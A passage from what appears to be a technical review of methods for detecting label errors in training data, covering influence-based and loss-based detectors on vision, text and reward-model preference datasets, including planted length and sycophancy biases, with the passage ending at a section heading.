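On most datasets with rule errors, correcting the 10% of labels that a detector rated least reliable improved the model more than correcting a random 10%. The most consistent detector was AGRA, which checks whether a label's gradient points in the same direction as the average gradient of a batch of other training examples.

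Deleting labels without a human check worked only with trusted validation data. George and colleagues chose how many labels to delete, along with the other settings, by measuring loss on a validation set. Deletion usually helped when that set was clean. When it contained the same rule errors as the training data, deletion brought no improvement, and deleting nothing usually appeared best. Automatic cleaning therefore needs validation data to choose a cut-off, even though self-influence can rank labels without it. George and colleagues ask why a team with clean labels wouldn't just train on them. A team that has people recheck the flagged labels mostly avoids the problem of choosing a cut-off, because its budget determines how many labels it can check.

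Deletion also tended to remove too many examples from the smaller classes. In preference data, it could similarly remove correct labels on unusual pairs, which can have high self-influence because of their leverage.

### Wrong answers in a question-answering dataset

Bejan and colleagues looked for both planted errors and errors that were already in Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries with Wikipedia passages and short answers. They first shuffled the answers of 10% of the examples so that each one changed, then ranked the examples by self-influence. The top 30% of the ranking contained 94% of these planted errors. They then looked up 205 examples in the ranking that experts had already checked. None of the examples with wrong labels was in the top 20%, and natural errors were mostly in the middle and lower parts of the ranking.

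The contrast looks large partly because the two cut-offs differ. The top 20% of the ranking contained only 29% of the planted errors, not much more than the 20% expected by chance. Most of the others were in the next tenth, where about two in three labels were planted errors. A reviewer who started at the top would have read a fifth of the dataset before reaching that part, and only one in seven of those labels would have been a planted error. Bejan and colleagues suggest that the top places were taken by other outliers that harmed the model more than the planted errors did.

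At the one cut-off the two tests share, the comparison is therefore 29% against none. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the 205 examples had wrong labels, which the paper's text doesn't report. If there were ten, a random ranking would leave all of them out of the top 20% about 11% of the time. If there were 30, it would do so about 0.1% of the time. Bejan and colleagues cite an estimate that 16% of the dataset's annotations are wrong, which would be about 33 of the 205. The number of wrong labels may be lower, because some of those examples may have a wrong passage rather than a wrong label, and because Bejan and colleagues counted debatable labels as right. The result is fairly good evidence that self-influence doesn't rank this dataset's natural errors near the top, but it doesn't show how large the gap between the two tests is.

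Their retraining results suggest another reason why cleaning can seem useless. Deleting the 10% of examples with the highest self-influence lowered the F1 score on the dataset's own test questions from 64.0 to 63.1. On TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions, deleting 5% raised the score from 20.6 to 23.5. Bejan and colleagues think learning a source's systematic errors helps a model score well on a test set from that source, so a team that checks its cleaning on such a test set may wrongly conclude that the cleaning failed.

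Self-influence did much better on Paracrawl, which has 100 million German-English sentence pairs from the web, more than 90% of them noise. Deleting the 90% of pairs with the highest self-influence scores raised translation quality from 21.4 to 30.5 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations). But these scores came from a model trained on clean translations, whereas those in the question-answering experiments came from a model trained on the data being checked, which is the usual situation for a reward model.

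### Human labels for photos

Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, ran TracIn's version of self-influence on planted errors and on the human labels from CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. They also tested a simple classifier of their own, SEMD, and CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text and had not been trained on these labels. The scores are F1:

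| Data and errors | Labels wrong | TracIn | SEMD | CLIP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 60% | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10, class swaps | 30% | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10, a model's likeliest mistake | 10% | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.630 |
| CIFAR-10, human | 17% | 0.914 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| CIFAR-100, random | 60% | 0.908 | 0.898 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100, class swaps | 30% | 0.715 | 0.851 | 0.686 |
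| CIFAR-100, a model's likeliest mistake | 10% | 0.618 | 0.580 | 0.328 |
| CIFAR-100, human | 40% | 0.774 | 0.739 | 0.779 |

TracIn had a lower F1 on human errors than on random ones in both datasets, but F1 depends on how common errors are. A detector that catches 97% of wrong labels and wrongly flags 4.5% of right ones has an F1 of 0.97 when 60% of labels are wrong and 0.89 when 17% are. TracIn scored above that on the human labels in CIFAR-10, at 0.914, so its lower score there doesn't show that human errors are harder to find. For CIFAR-100, the same calculation gives 0.86 at a 40% error rate, but TracIn scored only 0.774, which is lower than the error rate alone would explain. These figures are rough, because a model trained on fewer wrong labels should also be better at finding them.

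TracIn ranks labels but doesn't estimate how many are wrong. Srikanth and colleagues used the estimate from confident learning as the cut-off, and it was close to the best possible one. A team without such a good cut-off would get lower F1 scores.

The methods also ranked differently on human labels than on planted errors. SEMD was first or second of the five methods in every test with planted errors, but fourth on one set of human labels and last on the other. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that its predictions resemble the annotators' own. CLIP alone was the weakest method on several kinds of planted error but the best on the human labels in CIFAR-100, although only by 0.005. When the researchers planted content-dependent errors in 60% of the labels, CLIP alone did far better than the methods that had learned from those labels.

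Each photo had one human label, and the labels came from a large pool of workers, although the paper describes them as the work of "a single human annotator". The experiment therefore can't show whether self-influence would find one careless person's mistakes.

### Planting mistakes that people really made

Chong and colleagues developed three ways to plant human errors while controlling their number. All three reuse mistakes that annotators had already made:

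| Method | What it plants | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Dissenting label | Individual labels that differ from the final one, picked at random | Individual labels and a better final label |
| Dissenting worker | Every dissenting label from one random annotator, then from another, until there are enough errors | A code for each annotator |
| Crowd majority | The crowd's combined label wherever it differs from the final one | Final labels from a better source, such as experts |

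The dissenting-label method simulates imperfect quality control. Its errors depend on the content, because annotators disagree more often about confusing examples. The dissenting-worker method produces errors specific to individual annotators, and the crowd-majority method produces errors that most annotators share.

Chong and colleagues used the first two methods to plant errors at a 5% rate in TweetNLP, a set of tweets labelled with parts of speech, and in SNLI, where annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. They also made a version of TweetNLP with every crowd-majority error, about 20% of the labels. To detect the errors, they fine-tuned language models on one part of the data, errors included, and ranked the labels in another part by loss. This method doesn't use influence.

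They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as a reviewer works down the list to find all the errors. A random ranking scores the error rate itself. Here are the results for an older classifier built on word vectors and for an average of three pretrained language models:

| Data | Random ranking | Older classifier | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
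| TweetNLP, 5% wrong | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| SNLI, 5% wrong | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| TweetNLP, crowd majority, 20% wrong | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The drop from 0.68 to 0.48 understates the difference between the two versions of TweetNLP, because more errors should make a high score easier to get. The pretrained models did almost 14 times as well as a random ranking when 5% of the labels were wrong, but just over twice as well on the crowd-majority errors. The rate and the pattern of the errors both changed, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But the better models more than doubled the score on the 5% errors and barely raised it on the crowd's shared errors, which suggests that a more capable detector doesn't make shared errors much easier to find.

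Chong and colleagues found that at a 5% error rate, random errors in TweetNLP had distinctively high losses, while the losses of planted human errors overlapped much more with those of correct labels. Label errors that people had verified in IMDb film reviews showed the same overlap, so the planted human errors seem realistic.

Errors in the test set can also hide the damage. A model trained on either version of TweetNLP scored 89.3% on test labels with the same kind of errors, but its true accuracy was very different:

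| Errors in TweetNLP | Measured accuracy | True accuracy | Measured after corrections | True after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% wrong | 89.3% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| Crowd majority, 20% wrong | 89.3% | 82.0% | 88.5% | 82.0% |

With 5% errors, measured accuracy is lower than true accuracy, because the model is often right where the test label is wrong. With shared errors, it is higher, for the reason explained earlier. For the last two columns, the researchers corrected as many of the most suspect validation and test labels as there were errors, and used the corrected validation labels to choose between training runs. This almost closed the gap between measured and true accuracy with 5% errors, but left most of it with shared errors.

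People who check flagged labels also make mistakes, so the reliability of precision figures based on human checks depends on how accurate the checkers are. Chong and colleagues repeated an earlier study's label checks on Amazon product reviews, using new workers and stricter quality controls. The earlier workers had agreed on a replacement label for 302 reviews, but the new workers judged the original label correct for 117 of them.

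### A benchmark with four kinds of planted error

AQuA, a benchmark by Goswami and colleagues, covers more types of data than any of these experiments. It compares four detectors on 16 datasets of images, text, tables and time series, with errors planted at rates of 2%, 10% and 40%. None of the detectors ranks labels by influence. Two of them, the area under the margin method (AUM) and confident learning, appeared earlier in this report. Of the other two, CINCER also looks for suspicious margins, and SimiFeat compares each label with those of similar examples.

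Goswami and colleagues conclude that uniform and asymmetric errors are the easiest to detect and that class-dependent and instance-dependent errors are much harder. But the scores for class-dependent errors vary widely between datasets. SimiFeat scored 99.8 on a mushroom dataset and 47.1 on recordings of whale calls.

The benchmark's evidence on instance-dependent errors is weaker than it looks, because it scores detectors by weighted F1, which gives credit for recognising right labels as well as wrong ones. A detector that flagged nothing would average 75.8 over the three error rates. With uniform errors, AUM scored between 75.0 and 76.0 on 15 of the 16 datasets, so it was probably flagging almost nothing. With instance-dependent errors, it scored between 69.4 and 70.1 on 14 of the 16.

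Difficulty doesn't easily explain a drop of about six points on such different datasets. A more likely cause is that the instance-dependent versions contained more wrong labels, since a detector that flags nothing scores lower only when the error rate rises. On the IMDb reviews, SimiFeat's score fell from 78.5 to 74.5, but its lead over AUM grew from 2.9 points to 4.8. The benchmark therefore doesn't establish that instance-dependent errors are harder to find.

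AQuA also implements Chong and colleagues' three methods of planting errors, which would be a more realistic test, but the published experiments don't use them.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work hasn't settled how much harder it is for attribution methods to find human errors than random ones. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* recommends using self-influence to decide which labels to audit first, but its own test used random errors. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) compares several influence methods, including TracIn, on the human labels in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. This comparison is more realistic, but it doesn't include random errors at the same rates, so it can't measure the difference in difficulty.

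The clearest recent result on how well self-influence finds human labelling errors comes from the 2026 test by Li, Fan and colleagues on CIFAR-10N, described earlier. Self-influence did poorly, probably in large part because the networks had memorised the errors rather than because people had made them.

Artificial errors are becoming more realistic. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) generates labels that are closer to the spread of answers people gave for the same kind of photos than those of an existing generator, especially at high error rates. Nobody appears to have used these labels yet to test an attribution method.

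Errors that most annotators share are still hard to detect in current data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of 400,000 labelled documents. Nobody had specified the boundaries between categories, so the same mistakes recur in the same direction in the training, validation and test sets. A model trained on these labels learned the mistaken convention and gave the wrong labels high confidence, so confident learning could not reliably find them. The paper argues that ranking labels by loss or by the area under the margin has the same weakness, and it relies on human review to estimate the error rate.

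## Experiments on preference data

Only one published experiment appears to have planted systematic errors in human preference labels and searched for them with data attribution. In it, Min and colleagues biased the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data towards long responses and, separately, towards sycophantic ones. Other experiments test attribution less directly, by checking whether a model improves when its developers drop or reweight the labels identified by attribution scores.

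### Planting a taste for length and flattery

Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses that annotators had judged for helpfulness. They made every label in a fifth of the pairs favour the longer response, which reversed 6.56% of the labels in the dataset. The new labels look as if an annotator who always picks the longer response had judged that fifth.

For the second bias, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate each response for sycophancy from 1 to 5, and averaged the two ratings. If the chosen response scored lower than the rejected one by less than 1.5 points, they reversed the label. This changed 4.17% of another 15,000 labels. The models' ratings are a rough guide, since on 100 responses they had a correlation of 0.56 with the combined ratings of two researchers. The two researchers' ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with each other.

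The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as a reward model on each dataset and scored every training label with the compressed version of DataInf described earlier. They used a different validation set for each bias. The length set contained 2,629 pairs in which the shorter response was preferred (the Concise set), and the sycophancy set contained 171 pairs in which the less sycophantic response was preferred.

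They compared influence with four other scores. Two were the reward model's confidence in the label and the entropy of its predictions. The other two measured how far a training pair's internal representation was from those of the validation pairs. Average precision in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Score | Length, AUROC | Length, average precision | Sycophancy, AUROC | Sycophancy, average precision |
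|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation influence | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |
| Random ranking | 0.500 | 0.066 | 0.500 | 0.042 |

Influence clearly did best, even though Min and colleagues gave the two distance methods an advantage by reporting their results from whichever of the network's 32 blocks produced the highest AUROC. Confidence produces the same ranking as training loss, so the first two rows also compare influence with the alternative that needs the least compute. The researchers didn't test self-influence.

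A team using these scores would have to check about 5,500 of the 15,000 labels to find 80% of the planted length errors, and only one in seven of those labels would be a planted error. To find the same share of the planted sycophancy errors, it would have to check about 7,800 labels, just over half of the dataset.

Min and colleagues also showed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro three worked examples and asked them which response in each pair was more helpful. At the same rate of false alarms, influence found more of the length errors than either model, by 5 and 26 percentage points, and more of the sycophancy errors, by 15 and 12 points. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples didn't help. Both models date from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how current models would do.

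### How much depends on the validation set

The researchers repeated the length test with different validation data:

| Validation set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| HH-RLHF pairs whose shorter response won (Concise) | 0.800 |
| HH-RLHF pairs whose longer response won (Verbose) | 0.202 |
| HelpSteer2 pairs whose shorter response won | 0.620 |

With the Verbose set, the scores tended to rank the planted errors as less harmful than the other labels. Reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.798, almost the same as with the Concise set. Both validation sets contain ordinary human labels with no planted errors. If the scores mainly measured whether a label chose the better response, they should have ranked the planted errors as harmful with either set. The opposite results suggest that the scores mostly measured whether a label favoured the longer response. Min and colleagues accept that influence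 functions may respond more to verbosity than to quality here. With the complete validation set, which has both kinds of pair, the scores still identified some of the errors, but less well than with the Concise set.

The HelpSteer2 result is a reason for caution about reusing trusted labels from another project. HelpSteer2 has more varied prompts than HH-RLHF, and a newer model wrote its responses. The 145 validation pairs also favoured the shorter response, but the AUROC only roughly matched that of the reward model's confidence, which needs no validation data.

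The set was probably large enough. When Min and colleagues drew smaller samples from their own validation sets, the AUROC stopped improving at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. A set that small is cheap to label, but choosing the right pairs requires knowing which bias to look for.

### Would a simple rule do as well?

A team that suspects length bias could skip the reward model and flag every label whose chosen response is longer. This rule catches every planted length error, because the researchers made those errors by marking the longer response as chosen. Its AUROC therefore depends only on how many correct labels it also flags, which we can estimate from the paper's figures in two ways.

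The longer response won in 3,492 of the 6,121 validation pairs, or 57%. If that share was the same in the training data before the errors were planted, a rule that flags every label favoring the longer response would flag 57 of every 93.4 unflipped labels, or 61%. Because the rule also catches every flipped label, its AUROC would be 1 minus half its false alarm rate, or about 0.70.

The rule probably scores lower, given how many labels were flipped. Making every label in a fifth of the dataset favour the longer response changed 6.56% of all labels, so the shorter response had won in only about a third of those pairs. If the same proportion holds in the rest of the dataset, the rule flags 72% of the unflipped labels and scores 0.64.

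Both scores are higher than those of the four alternatives Min and colleagues tested, but influence beats the rule. To reach 0.80, in at least 67% of comparisons influence must rank a planted error above an unflipped label that also favours the longer response. The rule can't separate those two at all. The gap is larger in average precision, which is 0.24 for influence and about 0.10 for the rule. Some of influence's lead may come from how much longer the chosen response is, which a slightly better rule could also use.

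Flagging every label that favors the more sycophantic response may detect sycophancy errors better than influence does. In the validation data, the chosen response was the more sycophantic one in only 150 of 1,071 pairs. If the training data was similar, this rule would have an AUROC of about 0.93, compared with 0.711 for influence. The comparison is partly circular, because the rule would use the same ratings that the researchers used to plant the errors. The rule would also require rating all 30,000 training responses, while influence needs ratings only for the validation pairs.

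The planted biases were also relatively mild. Min and colleagues flipped at most about 20% of the labels on pairs where people had preferred the shorter response, so most of those labels still favoured the right response. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when most annotators make the same mistake and the reward model learns it.

Other errors in the data could make length bias harder to find. When Wu swapped HH-RLHF labels at random, the correlation between response length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. A reward model that relies on length will assign a higher probability to a label that wrongly favours the longer response.

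### Did the reward models learn anything besides length?

Min and colleagues tested whether the scores could repair the data by reversing the labels with the most harmful scores and retraining the reward model. Accuracy on the Concise set rose from 49.9% to as much as 64.1%, above the 58.5% they got with the original data. They suggest that the reversals also corrected biased labels already in the original HH-RLHF.

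The full results point to another explanation. The researchers report accuracy separately for the Concise and Verbose sets. Converting these figures into how often each reward model prefers the shorter response, and weighting the two sets by size, gives:

| Training labels | Prefers the shorter response when people did | Prefers the shorter response when people didn't | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
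| With planted length bias | 49.9% | 55.1% | 47.1% |
| Top 3.28% reversed | 54.5% | 57.2% | 47.9% |
| Top 6.56% reversed | 59.4% | 59.2% | 48.8% |
| Top 9.84% reversed | 64.1% | 61.9% | 49.3% |
| Original data | 58.5% | 58.2% | 49.0% |

None of these reward models predicts people's preferences better than chance. The one trained on the original data gives the shorter response a higher score 58% of the time, whether or not people preferred it. Reversing more labels increased this share on both sets, which raised accuracy on the Concise set and lowered it on the Verbose set. The 14-point gain on the Concise set therefore reflects a stronger bias towards short responses more than an ability to identify better ones.

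These accuracies are surprisingly low. Yeh and colleagues reached 72% with the same base model in the HH-RLHF audit described earlier, although on their own test data. The published figures may contain a mistake. If they are correct, the length experiment shows that influence can find labels that favour long responses, but not that influence computed from a working reward model can recognise wrong labels. The confidence and entropy scores would also have had little chance of success, since they depend entirely on the model's predictions.

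The sycophancy results look better. By the same calculation, overall accuracy was 64% with the planted bias, 68% with the original data and 70% after reversing the 6.26% of labels with the most harmful scores. With only 321 validation pairs, these differences could be due to chance, but the reward model had clearly learned something about which responses people prefer.

### Wrong labels in the original data

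Besides planted errors, Min and colleagues looked for real annotator mistakes. They trained a model on the original labels and, for each bias, selected the 100 labels with the most harmful scores. Four people then chose the more helpful response in each of those pairs and in 100 random pairs for comparison.

| Labels checked | Wrong | Right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for length bias | 47 | 38 | 15 |
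| Random, same data | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Flagged for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random, same data | 33 | 59 | 8 |

This is the best evidence so far that attribution can find errors in human preference labels. Flagged labels were wrong more often than random ones, by 34 percentage points for length (95% interval roughly 22–46) and 22 points for sycophancy (roughly 9–35), and neither difference is likely to be due to chance. In one flagged pair, a user asked whom to call when locked out of a car. The short response suggested the manufacturer's roadside assistance number, but the annotator chose a long one about using an app to get a jump-start.

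The higher precision for sycophancy is misleading because a third of the random labels in that dataset were also wrong by the checkers' standard. Flagged labels were therefore only 1.7 times as likely to be wrong as random ones, compared with 3.6 times for length.

Two of the four checkers co-wrote the paper. The researchers removed the labels and shuffled the responses to hide which one the original annotator had chosen. But in a list compiled to expose length bias, the chosen response will usually be the longer one. A checker who knows the purpose of the experiment could guess the original label from the lengths, and might lean towards the shorter response. Separate results for the two outside checkers would help show whether this happened.

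The random sample is also an easy baseline to beat. A fairer baseline would be a random sample of labels whose chosen response is much longer than the rejected one. The influence scores would have added very little to selecting by length if 40 of 100 such labels were wrong, but a lot if 15 were.

### A simulated expert and non-expert

Min and colleagues also tested whether influence can correct an annotator's habits instead of individual labels. They invented two annotators, Alice and Bob, who judge responses from HelpSteer2 by their human scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each annotator multiplies the four scores by personal weights, adds the results and prefers the response with the higher total.

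Alice, the expert, gives correctness a weight of 1.04, coherence 0.46, complexity 0.47 and verbosity −0.33, so she counts verbosity against a response. In one version of the experiment, Bob's weights are 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3. Suppose response A is two points more correct than response B, equally coherent, one point less complex and two points less verbose. Alice's weighted total is 2.27 higher for A, while Bob's is 6.9 higher for B. Bob's error is specific to him as an annotator, but it also depends on the content, because he goes wrong mainly when quality and verbosity conflict.

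Bob labelled 8,218 training pairs and Alice labelled about 430 validation pairs. The procedure for correcting Bob has three steps:

1. Train a reward model on Bob's labels and score each label by its influence on the loss over Alice's labels.
2. Split Bob's labels at the median, and treat the half with the more harmful scores as wrong.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two halves using the differences in the four scores. Its weights become Bob's new weights.

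Agreement with Alice rose by an average of 15.8 percentage points across five versions of Bob, from 73% to about 89%. The two distance-based methods lowered agreement. As in the earlier tests, about 50 of Alice's labels were enough.

The second step is crude because only 27% of Bob's labels disagreed with Alice's. Even with a perfect ranking, 46% of the labels in the "wrong" half would have been right. The procedure still worked because the classifier needs only the general direction in which the two halves differ. Scores too unreliable to correct individual labels may therefore still reveal systematic errors.

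However, the task is easier than correcting a real annotator, because Bob never makes a careless mistake, he and Alice agree on all four scores for every response, and he can change his weights exactly as the classifier recommends. A more direct solution would be to fit a logistic regression to Alice's roughly 430 labels. This should recover her weights almost perfectly, since her labels follow a fixed formula with four weights. Min and colleagues rule this out by assuming that Bob doesn't have the four scores for Alice's pairs, but a real annotator could score them. The reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, far less than Bob's agreement with Alice did.

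### Removing the labels that seem to do harm

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used human comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts, without planting any errors. They removed the training labels with the most harmful influence scores and retrained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B. The largest gain in accuracy, 1.5 percentage points after removing 10% of the labels, was not statistically significant.

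Their test set of 1,000 pairs was too small to detect such a gain reliably. If the two reward models disagreed on a tenth of the pairs, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.5 points would require about 3,500 pairs. The researchers also tried several amounts of pruning, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. With 15% of the labels removed, accuracy was about the same as with the full dataset.

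Even a significant gain would be weak evidence that pruning removes systematic errors, because the 100 validation pairs were a random sample from the same data collection as the training pairs. Any habit the annotators shared would appear in both sets, and the earlier analysis of biased validation labels shows that influence scores for the resulting errors shrink towards zero. Pruning could remove individual mistakes but would probably leave shared ones in place.

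To save computation, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also gave the reward model the summaries without the original posts. Annotators had read the posts and could reject a well-written summary because it got a fact wrong. The reward model had no post to compare the summary with, so a careful annotator's label can look like an error.

Removing the 30% of labels that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful lowered the reward model's accuracy to chance, and removing the 30% that influence functions ranked as most helpful lowered it to about 56%. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that both methods can find helpful labels than that they can find harmful ones.

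### A label's value and its correctness

A harmful score need not mean that a label is wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, studied DPO, which needs no separate reward model. They trained two small models on 5,000 pairs, scored each pair by gradient similarity to 3,000 validation pairs and divided the training pairs into three equal groups. Then they continued training on one group at a time and measured the effect on 300 test pairs:

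| Training pairs used | Test loss | Average test margin |
|---|---|---|
| Most harmful third | Rises | Falls below zero |
| Middle third | Falls steadily | Rises |
| Most helpful third | Falls, then rises | Rises |

The first row shows the result one would hope for. The last row is more surprising, since the pairs with the best scores eventually made the model worse. Zhang and colleagues explain that these pairs greatly increase a few margins while reducing many others. They recommend a "truncated influence function", which keeps pairs with middling scores and discards those at both extremes.

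Calculating the scores took almost ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a model with a billion parameters, so the researchers replaced them with two quicker measures. One is the model's margin for the pair, and the other is how much lower the loss on the pair is for a copy of the model trained on the validation set. Keeping only pairs in the middle range of both takes about five minutes. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 64% of pairs that passed this filter. On the prompts from their main dataset, an AI judge preferred its responses to those of the model before preference training 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.6% after training on all the pairs and 74.8% after training on a random 64%.

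The selected pairs differed from model to model, and overlapped more within a family of models than between families. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quality of a preference label depends on the model, so a pair that helps one model may harm another. This makes sense if quality means usefulness for training, since a model that already prefers the better response gains little from a correct label, while a weaker model may need it. But whether a label is correct doesn't depend on the model, so a detector that flags different pairs for different models must be measuring something besides errors.

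The data also can't show how well the method finds human errors, because GPT-4 rated the responses and the researchers planted no errors in the training labels. They flipped up to 40% of the validation labels at random. With 40% flipped, Llama 3.1 8B still scored higher when trained on the selected data (79.0%) than on the full dataset (77.6%).

That robustness may not carry over to finding wrong labels. One of the two quick measures doesn't use the validation set. Finding wrong labels also requires knowing which end of a ranking is likely to contain them, but the filter cuts equal shares from both ends, so it would select the same pairs even if every score had the wrong sign.

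### Reweighting labels to remove a style bias

In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet used a close relative of influence functions to correct a larger reward model. They trained Gemma 2 9B on a public preference dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, which rewrites each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs and the less elaborate one in Hard pairs, so a reward model that favors elaborate style will do well on Easy pairs and badly on Hard ones.

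The method scores a training label z by its susceptibility. It samples many sets of parameters close to the trained ones and records the loss on z and on part of the benchmark for each. If L(z) and L(z′) are the two losses, the susceptibility is

−Cov(L(z) − average training loss, L(z′)).

If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the value is negative, and giving z more weight should reduce the benchmark loss. Near a minimum where the loss is roughly quadratic, the samples spread out most in the directions of least curvature. The covariance is then proportional to ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), so the susceptibility equals the influence function up to a constant, and sampling estimates it without computing the inverse Hessian.

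Wang and colleagues then chose the change they wanted, a lower loss on Hard pairs and a higher one on Easy pairs, and solved for the training weights that should produce it. One version had three targets, one for each level of difficulty (Normal pairs have matching styles). Another had fifteen, because it also separated chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question. After retraining with the new weights, the average accuracies over five runs were:

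| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs shrank from 45 points to 17. Overall accuracy barely changed, because accuracy rose on Hard pairs and fell equally on Easy ones. This is a reasonable result of removing a bias, since the reward model can no longer use style to get Easy pairs right. However, RM-Bench was used both to set the target and to measure success. Accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell slightly with three targets and by 4.3 points with fifteen.

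The three-target version did much worse on safety questions that a model ought to answer. Wang and colleagues used the weights to trace this to a small class of training pairs, then confirmed the link with an ablation. This is stronger evidence than a pruning test that scores of this kind can locate the source of a particular behaviour.

A reduced weight doesn't show that a pair's label was wrong. A detailed response is often better than a short one, and labels that correctly favor it still train the reward model to score detail highly. To remove this bias, the method may have to reduce the weight of many correct labels. A team that treated the low-weight pairs as a list of errors would then waste much of its checking time on correct labels.

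The weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B also reduced the bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions without being recalculated, and partly reduced it in Llama 3.1 8B. This is compatible with the conclusion that a label's value depends on the model, because the two studies addressed different questions. Any model can learn to favour length from a dataset in which the longer response usually wins, whereas the labels that most improve a chatbot depend on what it has already learned. In both studies, results were also more similar within a model family than between families.

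### Tests with real annotators

No published experiment appears to have used annotators' identities to test data attribution on preference labels. The nearest substitutes are Bob, whose habits the researchers invented, and the planted length bias, which resembles the work of one extreme annotator. The summary comparisons that Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used include a code for each annotator, but they did not use it in their experiment.

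MultiPref would be a natural place to start because it has annotator codes. HelpSteer2 has none, so when Huang and colleagues applied their annotator model to it, they used each label's position in the record instead, as if the same person had given the first label for every pair. The patterns did differ by position. For example, labels in the first three positions had higher and less varied scores, while those in the sixth had the smallest differences between the two responses. The method improved training on both datasets. But a position can combine many people's labels, so a test on HelpSteer2 couldn't show whether attribution scores had found a particular annotator's mistakes.

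## Scoring annotators instead of single labels

A detector that is wrong about most of the labels it flags can still identify a careless annotator, because its random errors average out over hundreds of labels. The team only needs to judge whether one person's labels look worse than everyone else's, without knowing which ones are wrong.

### How weak scores add up

Suppose a detector flags 40% of wrong labels and 20% of right ones. Annotators as a group get 10% of their labels wrong, but one of them gets 30% wrong. The expected flag rates are:

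- group: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 20% = 22%
- careless annotator: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20% = 26%

The detector is unreliable for judging single labels, since only 18% of the group's flagged labels are wrong. But an annotator's flag rate becomes more precise with more labels. Its standard error is √(0.22 × 0.78 / number of labels), which is 2.1 percentage points for 400 labels and 0.9 for 2,000. The careless annotator's rate is therefore 1.9 standard errors above the group's with 400 labels and 4.3 with 2,000.

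The larger number matters when a team compares many people, because chance alone would put about five of 200 ordinary annotators more than 1.9 standard errors above the group's rate, but almost certainly none more than 4.3 above it.

Several methods can produce a score for a source of labels:

| Method | Takes in | Returns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed influence | Annotator codes, trusted validation set | Estimated effect of each annotator's labels | One scoring pass over the labels |
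| Leaving one annotator out | Annotator codes, test set | Actual effect of removing each annotator | One training run per annotator |
| Source-aware influence | Every individual vote, trusted validation set | A score for each vote, annotator and pair | One scoring pass |
| Shapley value | Annotator codes, test set | Each annotator's share of the model's performance | Many training runs per annotator |
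| Clustering by influence | A varied validation set | Groups of labels with similar effects | One scoring pass, plus people to read the groups |

### Adding up influence

Once a team has the validation influence of every label, it can score annotators by simple addition. In the earlier cell of n similar pairs, where a share f of the labels are wrong, a wrong label scores 1/n and a right one −f/(n(1 − f)). The average score for an annotator with error rate e is therefore

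(e − f) / (n(1 − f)).

An annotator's total influence is positive (harmful) if they make more mistakes than the group and negative if they make fewer. These scores are relative because training ends where the gradients of all the labels cancel, so the influence of the whole dataset adds up to zero. Even an excellent team will therefore usually include some people with positive totals. Totals also grow with the number of labels, so the average influence per label is better for comparing how careful annotators are.

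Koh and colleagues added up the influence of the examples written by each of the 380 crowdworkers behind MultiNLI, the dataset of agreeing and contradicting sentences. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their total influence. Workers who helped the model with fiction and face-to-face conversation tended to harm it on travel and government texts, or the reverse. An overall score for each worker hides this pattern and depends on the mix of genres in the test set. The model was simple and had 50.4% accuracy on a three-way choice, so a better model might show a different pattern.

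A large influence doesn't imply a high error rate either. The same researchers scored 28 automatic rules that labelled sentences about chemicals and diseases. A rule's influence depended on how many sentences it labelled, but not on how often it was right. Each rule could assign only one class, so removing a rule that labelled many sentences changed the balance between the two classes.

### Retraining without one source

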